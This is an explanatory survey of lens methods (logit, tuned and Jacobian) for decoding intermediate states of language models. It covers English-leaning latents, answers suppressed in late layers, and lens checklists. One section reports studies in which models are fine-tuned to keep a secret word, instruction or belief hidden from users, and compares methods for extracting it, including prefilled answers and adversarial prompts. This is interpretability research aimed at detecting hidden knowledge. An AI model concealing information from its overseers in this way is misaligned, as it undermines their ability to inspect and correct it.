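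Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested this by examining the same states in several ways. One method, which doesn't use W_U, finds which language's typical states a given state most resembles. Across models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it assigned much less weight to English than the logit lens did, especially between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. A tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, also favored the language of the task. On translation prompts without English, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2, weaker in the more multilingual Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus. Bayazit and colleagues note that no ground truth exists for a model's internal language, so their comparison can't establish which method is right.

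Interventions give some independent support for a role of English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found the same English-first pattern for content words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. When they added vectors to the stream to change what the model wrote, vectors computed from English text worked better than ones computed from text in the language in use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked English function words while a model translated from English into Nynorsk, a form of Norwegian. The combined probability of these words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. In translations that needed Chinese or Cyrillic characters, those characters stayed rare until layer 24. Swapping internal states between prompts, which doesn't require decoding the intermediate states, produced a similar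 timetable. However, some of the English may have come from the prompt, since the source text was English.

Other models favor other languages. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the early readings of one model, CAT-Thinking, were mostly Japanese even on a question in English, while Qwen-3 showed many Chinese tokens. Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar pattern with scripts. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote Malayalam words in Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic or Greek letters, pieces of the word in Latin letters often came first in the upper layers. They also found that replacing the outputs of five late heads throughout generation switched the model's Hindi from Latin letters to Devanagari every time, while replacing those of random heads did not. This result identifies a mechanism for choosing Devanagari, but doesn't show that the model needs the Latin stage. Together,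 the studies support a bias toward the dominant language or script of the training data, though how strong it looks depends partly on the method.

### Right answers that lose in the last layers

If the correct answer ranks high in the middle layers and then falls, the model may have had the information and failed to use it. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make this argument about letter counting in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with answers balanced between 1, 2 and 3. The models did little better than the 33 percent expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1".

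Yet simple classifiers trained on the residual stream could recover the correct count. Their accuracy was above 80 percent in most layers at the last token of the word. It fell below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model must answer, so some of the information is lost between the two positions.

Datta and colleagues then applied the lens to about 100 prompts that the model answered incorrectly, reading the stream in each layer before the heads and again before the feedforward layer. They measured how much the probability of the model's wrong answer exceeded that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by 4 percentage points in the second-to-last feedforward layer, then by about 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in its feedforward layer. In LLaMA3.2-3B, almost all of the late increase, about 7.5 points, came from the last feedforward layer. They call these parts negative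 components, meaning that they suppress the correct answer.

The lens result alone doesn't establish suppression. The experiment used only prompts the model answered incorrectly, so the gap had to be positive at the final layer. It would also be close to zero in any layer where both answers had little probability, and would then grow as the model became more confident, even if nothing lowered the right answer's logit. Tracking the right answer's rank or the logit difference through the layers would distinguish suppression from growing confidence. A second experiment is more persuasive. Replacing the output of one last-layer head in Qwen with its output from a prompt where the model favored the right count weakened the model's preference for that count, by 10 to 15 percent of the difference in preference between the two prompts. This supports suppression by that head, but not necessarily by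 the feedforward layers.

Ruscio and Thompson used a stricter test for facts, such as who wrote a book. They counted the right answer as readable only if its highest probability in the middle layers exceeded that of every decoy. They drew up to eight decoys from the answers to similar questions. By this standard, the right answer was readable for a substantial fraction of the questions that models got wrong, whether the researchers used the logit lens or either of two trained decoders. When the researchers strengthened the final state in the direction of the right answer, to a level typical of the model's successes, most models chose the right first token in most failures, but most of the complete answers were still wrong. A readable first token is therefore weak evidence that the model could have produced the whole answer.

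### Secrets that a model has learned to keep

The lens might also reveal information that a model withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one secret word but never says it, and the word appears in neither its training data nor its prompt. For a model whose secret was "smile", the lens probability of that word peaked around layers 30 to 37 as the model wrote hints, often at small words such as "a" or "the".

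The researchers turned this into an automatic search. They averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response, removed the tokens the model had written, and took the highest-ranked ones as guesses. The table shows how often each method found the word at least once in ten responses and how often it was right on a single response.

| Method | At least once in ten | Single response |
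|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Logit lens, first guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

The lens worked better than direct questions, but reading the model's hints worked better still. That comparison somewhat understates the lens's usefulness, since a model with a real secret wouldn't normally give hints about it.

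The same group's next study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two other kinds of secret: an encoded instruction in the prompt and a belief about the user's gender. A smaller language model had to guess the secret, with or without the lens's top tokens. On ordinary prompts, the tokens improved its guesses in most settings. As a control, the guesser was also given tokens from the same model before it was trained on the secret. These gave little or no help, so the improvement didn't come just from having extra words.

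The lens helped less when users asked about the secret directly, because a model can refuse such a question without representing the secret, leaving nothing for the lens to read. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the instruction and gender secrets, without access to the model's internals. For the secret word, all the methods were largely ineffective on direct questions.

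The study also corrected an earlier draft in which the lens had worked unrealistically well on the secret-word models. Those models had been trained only on the guessing game, which biased their internal states toward the secret on any topic. Mixing in ten times as much ordinary chat reduced the problem. The 20 models in the first study were also trained only on the game, so that study's success rates may be too high.

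### What a reading supports

A high rank shows that a token is decodable at that layer and position, but the model may not output it. The toy model, for example, favors "Rome" after layer 1 but answers "Paris". Later layers may not use the decoded information either. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, distinguishes between decodable and used information, so it changes the decoded states to see whether the output also changes. Claims about what a model believes are stronger still. Ruscio and Thompson avoid them and describe an answer only as readable by a particular method.

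A token's absence from the readings is even weaker evidence, because the stream holds a lot of information unrelated to the next token. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about one object in a picture, and classifiers could recover the colors and number of the other objects from the stream almost perfectly. Some of what the lens misses also affects behavior. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its stream. For 14 combinations of task and model, the vectors worked although the lens failed to decode the right answers. The vectors were most effective in layers 2 to 8, but answers generally became readable only in layers 28 to 32.

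## Judging whether an intermediate layer can be read with the output matrix

The final state is the state after layer l plus everything that later layers add to it:

x_L = x_l + (sum of all updates after layer l)

The logit lens sets the second term to zero, so its reading is always what the model would output without its later layers. Most people use the lens to learn what the state already contains. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the further assumption this requires, that the intermediate layer stores a concept along the direction the concept will have at the output. If the assumption is false, the lens still ranks the tokens, because W_U produces a score for every token from any vector.

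### Why the assumption roughly holds

Two reasons came up with nostalgebraist's original post: a residual layer keeps its input unless it computes a change, and weight decay favors many small changes over a few big ones. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a third, gradual refinement, which they adapt from work on image classifiers. Let loss(x) be the prediction error that results from applying the output step directly to a state x. If the updates are small, then

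loss(x_L) ≈ loss(x_l) + (sum over later layers of update · gradient of the loss at that layer)

Training lowers the left side, so it tends to produce updates that point against the gradient. Such an update improves the prediction that W_U would have given one layer earlier.

In Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, the updates at every layer pointed against the gradient at least 95 percent of the time. The cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in size (1 would mean the same direction). That is still far more than chance would produce, since random vectors in a space with millions of dimensions rarely get beyond 0.0006. But even at a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25 percent of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The layers therefore refine the readable prediction, but most of what they write serves some other purpose or affects the prediction only later.

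Belrose and colleagues also removed the layers of the same model one at a time. Removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other barely changed the model's predictions. This fits the idea that neighboring layers use similar coordinates, but it doesn't show that the lens is reliable in the middle of the network, because a reading after layer 10 skips 22 layers at once.

### Why nothing guarantees it

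The lens can mislead because a model could store its intermediate states in other coordinates and still compute the same function, as in nostalgebraist's example of a model that rotates its vectors. In the toy model, the state after layer 1 is (1, 7), which the lens reads as "Rome". If layer 1 had instead left (-1, -7), and layer 2 had accounted for the reversed sign and added (8, 8), the final state would still be (7, 1), giving the same output. But the lens would now give "Paris" 82 percent after layer 1, wrongly suggesting that the model had already reached its answer.

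*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that early states are close to the input token, while final states must suit W_U. This gives real models a reason to change coordinates somewhere in between, so the lens works near the output and often fails in earlier layers.

### The lens as the first term of an expansion

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, derive the lens from a general method for splitting up a model's computation. A Taylor expansion approximates a function around a chosen point, using the function's value and derivatives there. A jet of order k is the expansion cut off after the k-th derivative. Let D(x) = W_U norm(x) be the model's output step. Expanding D around the intermediate state x_l and evaluating the result at the final state x_L gives

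order 0: D(x_L) = D(x_l) + remainder

order 1: D(x_L) = D(x_l) + D'(x_l)(x_L - x_l) + remainder

where D' is the matrix of derivatives. The term D(x_l) in the first line is the logit lens before softmax. The remainder contains the whole effect of the later layers. For the toy model after layer 1, the lens logits are 0.4, 2.8 and 2.4 and the final ones are 2.8, 0.4 and 2.4, so the remainder is 2.4 for "Paris", -2.4 for "Rome" and 0 for "the". Nothing in the derivation makes the remainder small, and going to higher orders doesn't generally make it vanish.

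The same framework can also expand around each block's own output instead of the running total, which separates the blocks' contributions much as direct logit attribution does.

Chen, Xu and colleagues judged the remainder's size by computing the cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's actual logits, averaged over 100 sentences. The similarities were mostly between 0.85 and 1 for two sizes of GPT-2 and for GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021. The order-1 version came closer to the output than the plain lens did and gave more meaningful readings on GPT-Neo.

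These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The order-1 formula contains x_L, so it already uses what the later layers added. With the divisor frozen, D is linear (apart from constants) and the formula returns the final logits exactly at every layer, whatever that layer held. Cosine similarity also changes when the same number is added to every logit, even though the probabilities stay the same. In the toy model, adding 10 to every logit raises the similarity between the logits after layer 1 and the final ones from 0.58 to 0.99. KL divergence is a better measure here because it compares the probabilities. The derivation shows what the lens omits, but not whether the omission matters in a particular model.

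### Failures on BLOOM, OPT and GPT-Neo

Belrose and colleagues found that in small versions of BLOOM and OPT, two families of open models, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers. In those layers, a reader looking for the developing prediction would see the current token instead.

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, and tried passing the intermediate state through the model's last layer before applying W_U. This helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, even this extended lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32.

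They also measured a less visible problem, bias toward certain tokens. They averaged each token's lens probability over many positions in ordinary text, did the same for the final output, and compared the two averages:

bias of layer l = KL(average final output, average lens reading after layer l)

The lens has no bias if it gives each token the right probability on average, even if it is uncertain or wrong at individual positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens gave tokens between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the probability they should have had, on a geometric average weighted by the final output. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, despite the models' very different sizes.

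A biased reading can't represent a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, anyone can predict that "the" will rise later without looking at the prompt. But low bias isn't enough to make a lens good, because a lens that ignored the state and always returned the model's average output would have no bias.

Belrose and colleagues suggest reasons why the logit lens can fail at intermediate layers. Later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, and the model may come to rely on that average as a constant, which the lens leaves out. A few dimensions of the residual stream can also have extreme values in some layers but not in others. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the stream's statistics from then on.

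The third explanation is that the coordinates drift from layer to layer. For each layer, the researchers computed the covariance matrix of the states, which records how strongly each pair of numbers in the stream varies together across tokens. The further apart two layers were, the less their matrices resembled each other, even after the researchers removed the two extreme dimensions. The matrix often changed sharply at the last layer. Drift would explain these differences, but a layer that adds new information without moving the old would also change the covariance, so the failed readings are stronger evidence of drift.

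### Tests on newer models

The lens has not failed as completely on most newer models, but the depth at which it starts to work varies. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports how often the lens gave the right token at each layer of two models that process speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy reached 40 percent in the middle layers and climbed toward 100 percent from layer 21 onward. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19, then rose sharply at layer 21 and soon came close to 100 percent.

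In the 28-layer model of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability through layer 21. The paper interprets this to mean that the model had not yet selected a word. Equally, the model could have made progress in a form that W_U doesn't decode, and the lens alone can't distinguish the two. Gurgurov and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the last ten layers, because earlier states aren't trained to suit the output matrix and their readings can be poorly calibrated.

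Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that most of the lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers are outside the thousand most frequent in English Wikipedia. By contrast, about a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions are among the ten most frequent tokens. They suggest that because nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside the top thousand, a reading that fails to decode the state will usually produce one of those tokens. In deeper layers, the average lens probabilities moved toward the final ones. Other studies found a bias toward frequent tokens at the last layer, so a model's bias may not have the same direction in every layer.

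The largest models with published tests are Anthropic's. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, calls the logit lens reasonable in late layers and worse in earlier ones. It compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, which corrects each state with an average derivative before applying W_U. The two agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the logit lens still recovers much of the same content, though somewhat less reliably, and the researchers describe it as quite useful in practice. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, supports what it considers the study's core claims, including that both lenses work and that the Jacobian lens is better. Belrose and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to test the logit lens on each model rather than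 abandon it altogether.

### Directions that the output matrix barely reads

A layer may use exactly the right coordinates and still hold information that doesn't show up in the logits. W_U responds to some directions in the stream much more strongly than to others. Singular value decomposition measures this by finding a set of perpendicular directions and, for each, a singular value, which is the total size of the change in the logits when the normalized state moves one unit that way. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computed the values for three models:

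| Model | Directions | Largest | Second | Twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 21.8 | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 135.4 | 22.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 409.7 | 107.2 | about 32 |

In Qwen, a step along the first direction changes the logits more than nine times as much as an equal step along the twentieth, and none of the remaining 1,516 directions has a larger effect than the twentieth. The ratios aren't exact for the lens, because Miyashita used the matrix without folding in the final normalization's gain. Part of the first direction's effect may also be an equal shift in every token's logit, which doesn't change the probabilities. Comparing the sizes of these effects across models means little, because each model's normalization has its own scale.

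Directions that the output matrix reads weakly can carry a lot of information. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a few of the Jacobian lens's token directions could never reconstruct more than 10 percent of the variation between states. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a model whose feedforward units respond to recognizable patterns by design. Most of the units detected something specific, but only about half wrote vectors that decoded to a category of words, even with a learned correction for each layer. The concepts that matched no word in the middle layers were the abstract ones.

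A model can also use such information without any word for it appearing in the lens's output. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the Jacobian lens's top tokens. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared among them at three positions in the same passage. Claude followed the grammatical requirement both times, so it must have represented it in each case.

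### Concepts longer than one token

Each row of W_U corresponds to a single token, not a phrase. If a model is about to complete "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New York City", the lens can show "New" at that position, but "New" also begins "New Zealand" and "New Orleans". "York" and "City" have their own rows, but "York" would not be expected to rank highly as the next token until the model has produced "New".

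Gupta and colleagues used factual questions with answers of one to three tokens. Among the questions for which Llama 3-8B produced the right first token, 44 percent had answers longer than one token. For these, the usual practice of tracking just the first token measures only whether the model has found the start of the answer.

### Information kept for later positions

The final state at each position is used only to predict the next token. Attention heads at later positions also read the intermediate states, but through their own key and value matrices, so the information they use doesn't have to be readable with W_U. In nostalgebraist's example, GPT-2 had to keep some record of the first "plasma", although "plasma" was not a sensible next word at that point.

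The Anthropic study has causal evidence from Claude that adding a vector to a model's states can affect its output many tokens later without changing the text in between. The researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They then added the Jacobian lens's direction for "lightning" to the states at the user's message. Claude reported lightning when it named the thought, but didn't write the word earlier in its answer.

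In another test, Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, and ranked the rest of the word first only in the last few. Someone who looked only at those last layers, where the plain lens is most reliable, would have missed "orange".

### A checklist for a reading

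The first check is whether the reading after the last layer matches the model's real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* verified this match for every prompt. Four other checks test the intermediate layers, and they should use the same layers as the study and similar token positions.

| Check | What to compute | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by depth | KL(final, layer) and the share of matching top tokens, over many ordinary texts | The reading is no closer to the final output than the model's average output is |
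| Baseline | Each token's average lens probability at that layer on unrelated text | The token of interest scores about as high on unrelated text |
| Controls | Ranks of comparable tokens that shouldn't appear, and top tokens after shuffling the numbers in the state | The control tokens rank as high, or the shuffled state's list looks as meaningful |
| Known intermediate answer | Rank of an unspoken step in questions the model answers correctly | The step ranks no higher than plausible alternatives at any layer under study |

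The model's average output is a useful threshold for judging how well a layer agrees with the final output, because it is the best guess available without reading the prompt. A layer that does worse gives no usable picture of the prediction when read with the output matrix. The layer may store the information in other coordinates, or the model may not have computed it yet. A learned correction, such as the tuned lens, can help distinguish these cases. High agreement on easy text, such as the end of a common phrase, is weak evidence of high agreement on harder prompts.

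Belrose and colleagues' bias figure summarizes a whole layer, but a study of one word needs that word's average probability at the same layer on unrelated text as a baseline. If "Rome" has a probability of 2 percent after layer 20 on the Colosseum prompt and a baseline of 0.01 percent, the reading is specific to the prompt, even though the probability is low. If the baseline is also 2 percent, the prompt has not raised the probability and there is no effect to explain. The comparison text should be in the same language and format as the prompt, because a list of cities, for example, would raise the probability of "Rome" for reasons unrelated to the Colosseum.

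**Controls.** A list of related words can look convincing even when the vector that produced it is meaningless, so the lens should also be tested on meaningless vectors. Belrose and colleagues took the output vectors of feedforward neurons in a small Pythia model and scored how similar each vector's top tokens were to one another. The plain lens scored 0.080 on the real vectors and 0.069 on vectors from a shuffled weight matrix. The tuned lens scored 0.163 and 0.153. Because the tuned lens raised the score of the shuffled vectors by slightly more than that of the real ones, the higher score doesn't show that it makes the neurons more interpretable.

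Control tokens should match the target in kind and frequency, like the decoy answers that Ruscio and Thompson drew from similar questions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, target concepts almost never appeared in the readings unless the instructions named them, and just mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. So if the target word occurs in the prompt, the control prompt must contain it too.

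**Known intermediate answer.** This check needs a question whose middle step appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neuronpedia's interactive guide *jacobian lens* asks a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has; the unspoken step is "spider" and the answer is eight. The order of steps is even clearer in arithmetic. When Claude silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in later layers.

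If the plain lens never ranks "spider" above "ant" or "bee" on a question the model gets right, then failing to find an intermediate step with the lens on other questions isn't evidence that the model skipped it. The test needs many questions of different kinds, because the model may have memorized the answer to a single question without going through the step. It should also include a version that asks about the animal that makes honey, which should replace "spider" with "bee". If "spider" stays on top, the reading reflects the wording about legs and not the step.

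## Correcting the readings with the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

When the logit lens fails at a layer, W_U may still be usable if the state is first converted into the coordinates W_U takes as input. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both do this with one extra matrix per layer, leaving the final normalization and W_U unchanged. The tuned lens's matrix is trained to predict the model's final output as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens uses an average derivative, which measures how later states respond to a small change in the current one.

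### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues gave the tuned lens two learned parts. A constant, b_l, stands in for the average of what later layers add, and a square matrix, A_l, corrects for the drift in coordinates:

tuned lens reading after layer l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l x_l + b_l))

A multiplication followed by adding a constant is called an affine map. Each layer has its own map, and the language model itself doesn't change. Training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimize

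average over many positions of KL(final output, tuned lens reading after layer l)

The map is trained to match the model's own output rather than the next word in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the map for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned.

Training starts from the plain logit lens, with A_l equal to the identity matrix, and takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. For a model as wide as gpt-oss-120b, each A_l would have 8.3 million entries, while a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have 579 million. Belrose and colleagues found that such unembedding matrices took longer to train and often predicted worse.

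They tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. At every depth, its predictions had lower perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) than the logit lens's and were much less biased toward particular tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave plausible tokens in layers where the logit lens gave nothing interpretable.

A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with only a modest increase in error. The increase was larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (a rank correlation of -0.78), which supports the idea that the coordinates drift gradually. Belrose and colleagues also applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a set of conversations, this lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher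 than that of the Vicuna-trained lens.

### Predicting the output or showing the state

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its training target rewards anything in the state that helps predict the output, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a state has two numbers that are always equal in ordinary text, and later layers double the second to get the logit of "Rome". For the state (3, 3), the logit is 6. A regression that prefers small weights gives each number a weight of 1, which also predicts 6. But if an unusual prompt produces (3, 0), the regression predicts 3, while the model's logit is 0. The derivatives of the logit are 0 for the first number and 2 for the second, and using them as weights gives the correct logit in both cases.

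Belrose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They searched for the directions that most influence the tuned lens's output and removed them from the model's states. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the tuned lens relies largely on features that the model uses. However, a lens can rely on these features and still hide an intermediate step. If a state contains "Mars" and the model is about to name the planet's color, the best prediction of the output is "red", so the lens can show "red" instead of "Mars".

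### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of a final state changes when number j of an intermediate state changes. With x_(l,t) for the state after layer l at position t, the lens uses

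J_l = average of ∂x_(L,t') / ∂x_(l,t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t' from t onward

Jacobian lens reading after layer l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l x_l))

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. It includes later positions because attention heads there can read the state at t. The derivative on a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with how it is using the concept at that moment. Averaging over many prompts is meant to keep only the general tendency.

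If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. Later layers only add to x_l, so the derivative at a single position is the identity matrix plus the derivative of their updates. The logit lens leaves out the second term.

The toy model shows how the three lenses can differ. In the earlier version where layer 1 leaves (-1, -7), the logit lens misreads the sign, and the final state is (7, 1). Suppose layer 2 reverses the sign of layer 1's output, which gives (1, 7), and then adds (6, -6) on every prompt. The derivative of the final state with respect to layer 1's output is then -1 times the identity matrix. A tuned lens would learn the same matrix, along with (6, -6) as its constant.

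| Lens | Vector before normalization | Top token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (-1, -7) | Paris | 82% |
| Tuned | (7, 1) | Paris | 57% |
| Jacobian | (1, 7) | Rome | 57% |

The tuned lens correctly predicts the final output, including what layer 2 has yet to add. The Jacobian lens corrects the sign but leaves out the constant, because adding a constant doesn't change a derivative. It shows what layer 1 wrote, translated into the final layer's coordinates.

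The lens also gives each vocabulary token a direction at every layer, which is the token's row in W_U J_l. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used these directions to measure a model's uncertainty while it reasons, without needing labeled examples. They subtracted the directions for words that express certainty from those for words that express doubt, then measured how far each state pointed along the resulting direction.

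### Fitting the matrix and what it costs

Gurnee and colleagues publish the algorithm, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one of the numbers in the final state, add up its values over all positions, and compute the derivative of that total with respect to every stored state.
3. For each layer, average these derivatives over positions. The result is one row of that layer's matrix.
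4. Repeat this for every other number in the final state, then average the matrices over prompts.

Summing over positions in step 2 saves a lot of computation. A final state never depends on later tokens, so the derivative of the sum with respect to the state at t includes only positions from t onward. One backward pass therefore gives a row for every layer.

The published code differs slightly from the definition. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because heads use them as default targets and their states are atypical. For prompts of equal length, summing over all pairs of positions differs from averaging over them only by a constant factor, which the final normalization removes. The matrices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stop at the second-to-last layer, because including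 the last one sometimes added noise to the readings.

Each prompt requires as many backward passes as the stream is wide, so 1,000 prompts require 2.88 million passes for a stream of 2,880 numbers. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat both other lenses on their tests, and that more prompts brought only modest improvements. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the paper, reports in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that fitting a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 chips. Once the matrix exists, a reading takes one extra matrix multiplication. Braun and colleagues note that fitted matrices for some models are publicly available.

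### The comparison on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The concept was always a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered multi-step questions, questions in other languages, the order of arithmetic operations, rhymes, misspelled words, and passages that suggest a concept without naming it.

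A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. The researchers plotted the share of recovered concepts against the logarithm of k and scored each lens by the area under the curve. A lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and suggested concepts, and substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for rhymes and suggested concepts.

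A question about the color of Mars that didn't name the planet shows the typical pattern. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" until 58 percent of the way through the network, and after that it gave "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent onward, but "red" is a reasonable guess for any question about a color, so this doesn't prove that the model had worked out the answer by then. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens detects what kind of answer is coming and fills in the most likely one.

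The tuned lens scores low partly because of how the test is designed. The concept always differs from the output, so a lens that predicted the output perfectly at every layer would never rank the concept first. The scores show that the tuned lens is poor at finding intermediate steps, but they don't show that it fails to predict the output, which is what it was trained to do.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the model's states along each lens's directions. On questions with several steps, removing the intermediate concept's direction changed the model's output about twice as much with the Jacobian lens as with the others, measured by KL divergence. Some advantage is expected, since the Jacobian lens builds its directions from their effect on the output. In a second test, they swapped the amounts of two concepts in a state, such as two planets, and counted how often the model's answer changed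 to match the new concept. The Jacobian lens succeeded substantially more often than the others in all three sizes of Claude tested, which is harder to explain by how its directions are built.

The order reversed when the lenses were compared on how closely they matched the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature of the method, because the directions that best predict the output aren't the ones that best show how the model computes it.

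They also compared the lenses directly with one another on ordinary text. The table gives depth as a percentage of Sonnet 4.5's layers.

| Depth | Logit and Jacobian lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Directions almost perpendicular, readings unrelated | Directions close to the logit lens's, but different readings |
| 38–58% | Directions converge quickly, readings still differ | Readings differ from both |
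| 62–92% | Readings converge | Still differs from both, mostly showing the eventual output |
| Last few layers | Agree on the next token | Agrees with both |

The Jacobian lens is therefore most useful in the second row, where it starts to recover concepts that the logit lens misses. In the first third of the network, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings.

In those early layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its token directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's. When the researchers removed b_l, the two lenses gave almost the same readings. The tuned lens's better predictions there therefore came from b_l, which is the same for every prompt, so the improvement over the logit lens gives no information about the particular prompt. Much of it could come from giving common tokens more realistic probabilities. A_l x_l still affects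 the reading, however, so Gurnee and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the lens is ignoring the input.

### Where the improvement comes from

Gurnee and colleagues present the Jacobian lens as a correction for coordinates that change between layers. Nanda's review instead attributes most of its improvement over the logit lens to counting a state's effects on later tokens. Their paper includes a version that counts only a state's effect on its own position, which according to the review does only slightly better than the logit lens.

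The review illustrates this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the token "Jordan", the model has probably retrieved "basketball", but the word is unlikely to come next. The logit lens treats the state at "Jordan" as a prediction of the next token, so it may rank "basketball" low. The Jacobian lens also takes into account that state's effect on the output at "of", where "basketball" is the correct next word.

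The paper describes its results as fairly consistent across versions of the lens, and its researchers say that even the single-position version gives better readings than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their score might not show this improvement, because it counts a concept as recovered if any layer reveals it, so revealing it earlier doesn't raise the score. Nanda similarly notes that the concepts are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. For now, the evidence for the longer horizon is stronger than the evidence for corrected coordinates.

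Averaging also has drawbacks. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measured how strongly each position's state affects each later position and found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the total effect. It argues that averaging over every pair adds noise from unimportant positions and biases the lens toward words the model will say soon. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies which features the average preserves. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it finds that the lens gives more weight to directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A concept that the model uses differently in each context could therefore largely cancel out.

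### Replications on open models

Nanda and two colleagues fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts and wrote their own versions of the six prompt sets. They count the multilingual, misspelling and suggested-concept tests as successful replications, although the suggested-concept scores were low, which they attribute to accepting only one right answer per prompt. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of errors in the experiment or because the model is less capable than Claude.

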